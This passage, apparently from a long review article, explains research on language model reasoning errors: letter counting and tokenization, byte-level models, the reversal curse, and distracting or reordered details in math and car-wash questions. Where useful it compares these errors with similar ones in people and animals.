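- GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the tokenizer from its training data, had 10 confirmed cases among the 993 tokens tested.
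- OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178 among 993.

A person who has never seen the name "SolidGoldMagikarp" can still copy it letter by letter. A language model that receives the name as a single token, without its letters, cannot do this. Failing to repeat the name is therefore a very nonhuman error, but it reveals little about how the model processes ordinary words.

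### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models do without these tokens and process text one byte at a time, which for ordinary English text means one character at a time. If tokens cause an error, it should disappear in these models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and token-based models on about the same amount of text and then gave both kinds practice at editing words. One question, for example, might ask for every "e" to come out of "there", leaving "thr". These are the results for models with 3 billion parameters:

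| Task | Tokens, real words | Tokens, random strings | Bytes, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Replace a letter | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Swap two letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100% |

The middle column is a matched control within a single model. A random string such as "bdj" is unlikely to have its own token, so it probably reaches the model in very short pieces. The token-based model could delete letters from such strings almost perfectly, so it was able to do the task, and its failures on real words must come mostly from not having the individual letters in its input.

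The comparison between the two kinds of model is less controlled. The byte-level models did more computation on the same text, because it made a longer sequence, and their training used two extra methods. But the smallest byte-level model, with 200 million parameters, averaged 99% on the whole test, while the token-based model with 3 billion parameters averaged 81%.

Even with access to letters, a model needs practice using them. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model spelled words better than a token-based one (97.3% against 91.5%) but deleted letters correctly only 22.3% of the time and swapped them correctly only 1.9% of the time. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting a token-based model to bytes with brief extra training. The converted model didn't learn which letters words contain until its developers added spelling and editing tasks, which made up about 0.04% of the training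 data.

These editing tests don't include counting or arithmetic, so they can't show whether byte-level models would avoid those errors. The experiment with separated letters suggests that counting would remain difficult, because GPT-4o mini had a separate token for every letter and was still right only 7.9% of the time on the longer strings when it had to answer immediately. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found byte-level models much stronger on letter tasks but no clear winner on general tests.

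### Newer models

Leading models stopped failing the best-known examples some time ago. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered the "strawberry" question correctly without special prompting, though it took about 22 seconds. Models have also become better at counting without written reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measures what it calls counting capacity. Answering immediately, GPT-4 Turbo scored 25, GPT-4o scored no more than 48, GPT-5.4 scored 208 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 618.

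Counting capacity doesn't measure how accurately a model counts letters in ordinary words. The large tests of letter counting described above stop at models from 2024, so they don't show how often the leading models of 2026 still miscount when they answer immediately. The token-based models that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 show that the underlying problem remains in small models, even after practice. Singh and Strouse tested addition on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in March 2023, and already found a weaker effect in larger models.

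### People who cannot find the sounds in words

Adults who never learned to read have a similar difficulty with speech. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues reported that illiterate adults had trouble removing the first consonant from a spoken word, such as turning "tin" into "in". *Phonemes*, a review of research on the units of speech, cites this study and similar findings in young children and in Chinese readers who had not learned an alphabet. *Early Auditory Event-Related Potentials Are Modulated by Alphabetic Literacy Skills* argues that immaturity, which might explain the difficulty in children, can't explain it in the adults because they spoke fluently. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* notes that people who can read have usually also had more practice at artificial tests, so differences in schooling might explain it.

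These adults could hear the difference between "tin" and "in" and use both words correctly, but they couldn't treat the "t" as a separate sound and remove it. A language model can similarly have information about a letter in a token's vector without being able to delete the letter. Practice with an alphabet seems to help both. The findings also complicate Fromkin's use of slips such as "teep a cape", because speakers who can read may have learned to treat consonants as units partly from spelling.

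Fluent readers make a milder version of the error. When people search a passage for every "t" or "f", they often miss the ones in very common words such as "the" and "of", probably because they recognize these words as whole units. Unlike a model with a fixed tokenizer, a reader can look at the word again and find the letter.

### Interface or reasoning

An error comes from the interface if changing the form of the input removes it. Errors in editing the letters of real words and in adding numbers with misaligned digit groups are mainly of this kind, because the same models succeed when they get the letters or digits in a better form. Counting errors are only partly due to the interface. A model that must answer immediately miscounts long strings even when every letter is separate, so part of the problem is the limit on how much a network can compute before it answers.

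A wrong count of the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence about a model's ability to reason, because a system that reasoned well could make the same mistake if it received only tokens and had to answer immediately. The 9.11 error is better evidence. A model that writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8 has the right digits and enough space to work through the problem, but still applies the wrong rule.

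## The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to retrieve a fact in one order after learning it in the other. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. Because the model has to supply such facts from memory, the reversal curse is evidence about how training stores them, whereas many errors about letters and digits come from the form of the input.

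### Invented people and real celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty of the facts put the name first and another thirty put the description first. Each had 30 rewordings in the same order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then tested it with new wordings in both orders.

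| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model might learn something about the reverse order without learning enough to answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues looked at the probability that GPT-3 assigned to the correct name after reading the description. In versions from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it was no higher than the probability of a random name from the same data. Adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the models that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help, and neither did using a much larger set of facts.

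GPT-3 had almost no trouble reversing a fact that was in its prompt. After three worked examples, it scored between 96.67% and 100%, depending on the model's size and the direction of the reversal. GPT-3 could therefore draw the inference, and its failures were with facts it had learned in training.

To test this on real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though it had ten tries at each and needed to be right only once.

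The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts. Outsiders don't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the test included only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from identifying private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. People would probably also find it harder to name the child when given the parent than the reverse, since they have heard much more about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

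### When "B is A" follows from "A is B"

Researchers often summarize the reversal curse as a model learning "A is B" but failing to infer "B is A", but the second sentence doesn't always follow from the first. "Daphne Barrington is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne Barrington. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. For example, saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness means something very different from saying that a physical illness is the same as a mental one.

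A fair test therefore needs a relation with a valid inverse, such as husband and wife, and a question with only one right answer. Berglund and colleagues met this condition in their main experiment, where they intended each description to fit one person. Their celebrity test met it less fully because a parent can have several children, so they gave GPT-4 ten tries.

Even when the inverse is valid, a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might be predicting text reasonably if few texts mention her first. This defense doesn't work for the invented facts, because writers often vary the order of a sentence. A text that gives the name first makes it more likely that another text will give the description first. A good predictor would raise the probability of Daphne Barrington's name after the description of her film, but GPT-3 didn't.

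### Why training fills only one direction

GPT-3 and most other language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is". The model never has to predict "Alice" from "Bob" in that sentence, so the training objective doesn't directly reward strengthening that link.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A matrix can represent what this model stores. In the simplified matrix below, each row is the name in the question, each column is a possible answer, and a higher number makes that answer more likely. The training data contain two sentences, "Alice's husband is Bob"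 and "Carol's husband is Dan".

| Name in the question | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward block, at the top right, links each wife to her husband. The reverse block, at the bottom left, should link each husband to his wife, but it contains only zeros. If someone asks who Bob's wife is, Alice and Carol get the same score, so the model can only guess between them.

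A transformer calculates these scores by multiplying two matrices of weights, and a change to either matrix can alter every row, so the reverse links could in principle have appeared as a side effect. Their absence would be obvious if each score could change independently, because correcting a mistake about Alice's husband would then change only Alice's row.

Ma and colleagues showed that they don't. Under their assumptions, training tends toward the matrix that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favors matrices built from few independent patterns. For a matrix with two rows and two columns:

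nuclear norm = √(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|)

With only Alice and Bob, the matrix has rows (0, 1) for Alice and (x, 0) for Bob, where x is the strength of the reverse link from Bob to Alice. Its norm is √(1 + x² + 2|x|), which simplifies to 1 + |x|. The norm is smallest when x is zero, so training leaves the reverse link at zero.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy. Suppose the training data also include "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences, which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge, contain no information about the marriage, but fitting them requires a link from each name to itself. The rows become (1, 1) and (x, 1), and the norm becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Storing the reverse link now makes the matrix simpler, because the two rows are identical.

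The identity bridge solved the problem in a one-layer transformer. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained model, it raised accuracy on reversed questions about 100 invented couples from about zero to about 50%. This required the wording "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", because the plain version never worked. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number but 10% when each name was three tokens long. The models also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

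The proof depends on strong simplifications, including fixed attention to the words of the question. But *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already found the same asymmetry in the weights of transformers with several layers.

### Word order or missing logic

A model could also fail at reversed questions because it hasn't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this explanation from the effect of word order by training small autoregressive models from scratch on invented families. Suppose that the training text says "A is the father of B" and never states the fact the other way round. Two questions then test different things:

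- "Who is the son of A?" requires knowledge of the inverse relation, but A still comes before B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation, but B now comes before A.

If the models lacked the inverse relation, they should have had more trouble with the question about the son. With suitable training, they answered more than 95% of such questions correctly, but only about 50% of the questions about the father. They showed a similar gap on symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared when the training text gave people's jobs in both orders.

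This is good evidence that these models failed because of word order rather than because they didn't grasp the relation. The 50% is well above GPT-3's near-zero scores, perhaps because the training text described many other families in both directions. Zhu and colleagues used sentences built from templates and only a few kinds of relation, and they didn't measure the gap in models with ordinary pretraining.

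### Language models that fill in blanks

If the curse comes from predicting text from left to right, models that work differently should show it less. A masked diffusion language model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides, and it can write text by filling in blanks in any order. When Zhu and colleagues trained one on their invented families, it did about equally well in both orders. They treat this only as a qualitative result, because their method for training diffusion models was still immature.

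The usual explanation for why masked diffusion models mitigate the reversal curse is that hiding A in the sentence "A is B" gives the model practice in predicting A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. The blank comes before B in training ("___ is B") but after B in the reversed question ("B is ___"), and practice with one arrangement doesn't necessarily help with the other.

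Their explanation separates what the model stores from how it finds it. In a one-layer diffusion model, B contributes to the score of A as follows:

contribution = α × Y

Here Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the blank's attention to B. Common position encodings affect α but not Y. Training on "___ is B" increases Y, and the same Y helps answer the reversed question as long as the blank still attends to B. Suppose training raises Y from 0 to 6, and α is 0.5 in the trained order and 0.3 in the reverse. The contribution αY is then 3 in the trained order and 1.8 in the reverse. Training an autoregressive model on the same sentence doesn't directly strengthen the link from B to A, because the model never has to predict A from B.

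Jeon and colleagues found the signs their theory predicts in one-layer models and in LLaDA and Dream, two large diffusion models. The theory covers only one-layer models, and part of it relies on a statistical assumption about attention that they call an idealization.

Diffusion models still make some reversal errors. *DiffER* (2026) attributes these partly to names that span several tokens. If only "New" is hidden, the model can restore it from "York" without using the fact. *DiffER* therefore hides whole names, and also adjusts the training for uneven data and missing inverse relations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which editing a stored fact can change a model's answer in one direction but not the other.

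### One fact or two

The most direct remedy is to show a model both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. The models did much better on reversed questions. Collecting more text is less effective, because many facts are rare even in a collection the size of the internet, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

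In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what a model has learned when a remedy for the reversal curse works. They tested two methods that hide words in the training sentences. One used a model, such as BERT, that reads the words on both sides of a blank. The other kept an autoregressive model but preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden. They also tested a version of each method that never hid A, the name that comes first in the training sentence.

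| Test | Two-sided model | Autoregressive model with hidden words | Either model, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

An autoregressive model can therefore avoid some reversal errors without a change of architecture, but neither method works unless the model practices restoring A.

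The researchers then compared the models' internal activity just before they answered questions in each direction. The activity for the two directions was far apart, though it should have been closely related if both answers came from a single two-way fact. A linear probe also couldn't reliably distinguish whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. For the autoregressive model, this was true even when the other facts were unrelated.

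Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models probably store two entries, much as a paper phone book would need a second listing for looking up names by number. They acknowledge that the probe could have missed a nonlinear link between the entries. The distances are also hard to interpret because the model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activity might differ even if both answers came from a shared entry.

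### Current models

Leading models still do worse on reversed questions, although they no longer fail nearly all of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the item that comes later in the article, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes earlier.

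The researchers first tested whether each model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the fact and checking whether it could continue correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this test for 95% to 98% of the facts. But without written reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. A fact counted as recalled only if the model reliably answered two direct questions and two reverse questions about it. The models had particular trouble with rare facts and reverse questions.

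The reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the information but can't retrieve it. But the result is also consistent with the models storing each fact in only one direction. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played, which requires only the forward direction.

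Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. If the answer to a reverse question is a band, for example, reasoning may help because the model lists several bands and checks each one. Reasoning can therefore hide the curse without changing how the model stores facts.

### People and animals

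People who learn pairs of words show almost the opposite pattern. In a typical experiment, they study pairs of unrelated words, then see one word of a pair and try to recall the other. The psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that learning an association in one direction creates an equally strong one in the other. In 2002 Michael Kahana reported strong support for this idea. People recalled the pairs about equally well in both directions, and someone who could recall a pair in one direction could nearly always recall it in the other. If people stored each direction separately, they should more often have remembered a pair in only one direction.

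These experiments differ from a language model's training because people see both words together and can rehearse them in either order. This is closer to having a fact in the prompt, where language models can reverse it too. A better comparison would test people on facts they had picked up in one order without expecting a test.

People find long sequences harder to reverse. Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and that many experiments have found backward recall of lists harder than forward recall. But someone who needs the letter before Q can start at M and recite forward until they reach Q. This is more like a reasoning model checking several candidates than like GPT-3. GPT-3 showed no sign of having learned the reverse order, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect that stark.

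Some animals come closer to the machine pattern. In 1982 Murray Sidman and his colleagues trained monkeys and baboons to choose one picture after seeing another, then swapped the pictures' roles. The animals generally failed the reversed task, whereas most of the children succeeded. A 2023 brain-imaging study by Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues found a similar difference without requiring a choice. People and monkeys first learned which item followed which. People's brains then responded to mismatched pairs in both the learned order and the reverse, while the monkeys' brains responded to mismatches only in the learned order.

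Animals and language models fail in similar ways, but the causes may differ. In Sidman's test, swapping the pictures' roles also changed where each one appeared, so an animal could have failed because it had learned a picture together with its position. Researchers also showed that GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt but not one it had stored, and they can't make that comparison in monkeys, which have no prompt.

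## Irrelevant details and reworded problems

Language models can also go wrong when everything they need is in the prompt. In a well-known word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

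*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used problems like this to argue that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* also uses the kiwi problem as an example of how much a model's abilities can differ from a human's. Critics have questioned the statistics behind part of the argument in *GSM-Symbolic*, and it is debatable whether the detail about small kiwis is irrelevant.

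### One added sentence

Earlier research had found that a single irrelevant sentence can make a model much less accurate on math problems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, and added an irrelevant sentence to each. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides. The added sentence might say that her neighbor rides eight kilometers to the bus station every day.

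Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 72.4% of 4,000 altered versions. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Sometimes a model used the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap lasts Maria two months, and the added sentence said that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. One answer had Maria buying soap every ten months.

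The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered more than the size of its number. Codex scored 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a shoe size. It scored 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger.

Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems. This suggests that Codex could solve nearly all of the altered problems, but not reliably.

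Training can also help. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems in which they controlled the number and placement of distractors. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Models trained on problems with strong distractors did better, even on kinds of problems they had not seen in training.

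### New names, new numbers and a useless clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. In a separate test, they added a clause like the one about the small kiwis. They tested 25 models, including these five:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With a useless clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
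| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem made a small difference to some models and none to others. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score, usually by a lot. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause mostly didn't help.

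Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models convert phrases into operations without understanding them, for instance by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total. The question asks what he should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

### The statistical dispute

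The statistical objections concern the small drop on new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, then tested whether its 50 scores on the new versions differed from it. But the original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model that would get 87% right in the long run could easily score from 80% to 94% on a random set of that size. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the test should allow for uncertainty in both the original and new scores, and that several of the reported differences are not statistically significant when it does.

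Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant on those assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone with true understanding would get either every renamed version of a problem right or every version wrong, so any variation between versions counts against the model. This is a reasonable argument that the models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they do worse on new versions than on the originals, which was the evidence of memorization.

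Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. In their analysis, they allowed some questions to be harder than others and treated a question and its 50 versions as related. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. With four other prompt formats, the effect disappeared in 5 of those 8.

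Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and that this accounted for half of the remaining significant results. Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought arithmetic errors were an unlikely cause. When they checked the individual calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers, 98.9% were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the final score by about 2 percentage points. Gemma's score fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors might explain some of the drop, but probably not most.

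These criticisms don't apply to the useless-clause test. Długosz and colleagues left it out of their study, and a fall from 79% to 22% is far too large to be chance.

### Is the clause really useless?

A better objection to the kiwi problem is that a sensible reader might think the questioner wants to leave out the five small kiwis. People don't usually mention the size of five kiwis for no reason, and the word "but" suggests that those five are an exception.

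Some other clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview subtracted the donations and answered $39. This reading is understandable, because the "if" makes the donations sound like a condition of the question. o1-preview's answer about the school supplies is much harder to defend, because that question asks what Liam should pay now.

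More recent tests suggest that ambiguity explains much of the effect in newer models. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still lost accuracy when a new set of supposedly irrelevant clauses was added to problems. But GPT-5.5 checked the clauses and judged only 117 of 945 to be irrelevant. On those, the models' accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Because the checker was also a model, it may have kept the clauses that models most easily ignore. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their full set, so others can't check it in the same way.

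### Sentences in a different order

Changing the order of the sentences can also cause errors, even when no information is added or removed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this with logic problems made of invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each problem gave facts and rules and asked for a proof. The rules came either in the order the proof uses them or in another order.

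With twelve rules in the proof's order, GPT-4 Turbo gave a valid proof 96.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 84.5% in the other orders. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, fell from 88% to 57.5% with the rules in reverse order. The models often tried to use the rules in the order they appeared. If the next rule needed a fact they hadn't proved yet, they sometimes made it up.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 math problems, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85%. In one of these problems, Thomas withdraws fifty $20 bills. After he gets home, he spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The reader learns only afterward that he lost ten of the original bills on the way home. The right answer is 240 bills, but a model subtracted the ten at the end and got 290.

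The drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change of order, because Chen and colleagues prepared the problems by trying different orders until they found one that made a model fail. A person could also misread the story about Thomas, since the lost bills come so late. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people preferred some orders to others but didn't do drastically worse on simple logic when the order changed. They didn't give their own problems to people, and all the models they tested are now more than two years old.

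Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Autoregressive models read from left to right, which might make it harder to go back for an earlier rule. Or the models may have learned from texts that usually present the steps of an argument in order. The reversal curse also involves order, but it requires the model to retrieve a fact from training, whereas here all the rules are in the prompt.

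### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone who wants to get a car washed lives 50 meters from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five got it right every time. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes a similar question from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, about taking a car to a repair shop.

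The model's answer depends too much on what the prompt happens to include, both in the kiwi problem, which contains an irrelevant fact, and in the car-wash question, which leaves out a relevant one.

Li and colleagues studied the error in seven open models by changing the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For each distance d, they calculated a score:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash should be negative at every distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape:

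s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that usually chose to drive. Its score for a coffee shop 10 meters away was just +0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make the score negative, which favors driving. A model that starts at +8 and shifts by −5 will still recommend walking. The other six switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have got the right answer because its preference for walking was weak, and its answers still varied with distance in much the same way.

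A model might therefore answer "drive" either because the car has to be there or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person could carry. They gave the same questions to people and to ten models from 2025 and 2026.

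| | Chose the cautious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The last column would be 1 for someone who always noticed the requirement and 0 for someone who ignored it. The best model did about as well as people, and the other nine did worse. The human score slightly overstates how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most of their raters agreed.

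The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They were right in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other hidden requirements. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. New versions like this are useful because a model may have seen the answer to the original question online.

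Other researchers have found much higher failure rates by looking for difficult questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, and filled them with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the problem and declined the request 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%, and models did worse on requests with more distracting numbers. But Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

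In many cases the models had the necessary knowledge but did not use it, which is a failure of performance rather than competence. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but carried on with the task anyway. Wu and colleagues followed up on failures of this kind by asking about the relevant fact without the misleading task, and the models could often supply it.

Changing the prompt can greatly affect how often a model answers the original question correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of several formats. The model was never right with a plain prompt, but it was right 85% of the time when it had to describe the situation and the task before answering. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*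 (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right all 100 times with the same structured instructions, but at most 30% of the time when they were part of a longer prompt.

A prompt that only made a model more likely to say "drive" would also do well on this question. The follow-up study provides some evidence against this explanation, because all 100 correct answers mentioned that the car has to be there. On their paired questions, however, Li and colleagues found that asking four models to think step by step made almost no difference. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it choose the cautious option more often when there was no need.

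### Distraction, habit or interpretation

One possible cause of these errors is attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model gives every token in the prompt a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j

In this standard formula, no weight is ever exactly zero. If one relevant token has a score of 5 and 50 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, the relevant token gets about 75% of the total weight. With 200 irrelevant tokens, it gets about 43%. Training can widen the gap between the scores, but irrelevant text always has some influence.

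Simple distraction can't explain much of what the ten newer models tested by Li and colleagues get wrong, at least in short prompts. If it were the main cause, almost any extra text should do harm, and longer text should do more. But adding a harmless clause to the questions, such as a description of the couch's fabric, made almost no difference to these models. There is some evidence of a general effect in other models. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the correct answer. In Codex, even off-topic sentences lowered accuracy from 95% to about 81%.

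A second explanation is that models have learned habits from word problems. Textbook problems rarely include numbers the student doesn't need, and "but five of them" often comes before a subtraction. This would explain why models make such specific mistakes and training with distractors helps. The third explanation, suggested by the ambiguous clauses, is that the model assumes the questioner wouldn't mention something irrelevant.

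These last two are hard to tell apart because both predict that a model will subtract the small kiwis. Researchers could state in the problem that small kiwis count toward the total. A model that had misunderstood the question should then answer 190, while a model following a habit might still subtract five. They could also use clauses that resemble a subtraction but clearly can't affect the answer, like the one about last year's prices. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information is a weaker test because it could either correct a misunderstanding or interrupt a habit. In Codex it recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, so misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain that model's errors.

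The car-wash question is different because distance normally matters when choosing between walking and driving. A reader who assumes that the questioner is being sensible might also assume that walking is possible. Still, people nearly always noticed the hidden requirements in Li and colleagues' questions, so this assumption doesn't usually mislead them.

### The age of the captain

Schoolchildren make a mistake much like the one about the kiwis. In a problem well known among French mathematics teachers, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. Many children add the numbers and answer 36. They know that the captain's age has nothing to do with the number of animals, but they have learned that problems in math lessons have answers and that they should use the given numbers to find them.

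This looks like the habit that models may have picked up from similar problems. The two tests differ, though, because the captain's age can't be worked out, while the kiwi problem has a correct answer once the reader ignores one detail. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979, 1999 and 2002 in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even some adults, less accurate at solving problems.

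Most of the research on models doesn't compare them directly with people. Li and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, but Shi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on earlier studies of people that used other materials. Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that changing the names in a problem wouldn't affect a grade-school student who understood the math. They didn't give the kiwi problem to any students, so it isn't known how many would answer 185.

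## Likely answers and believable conclusions

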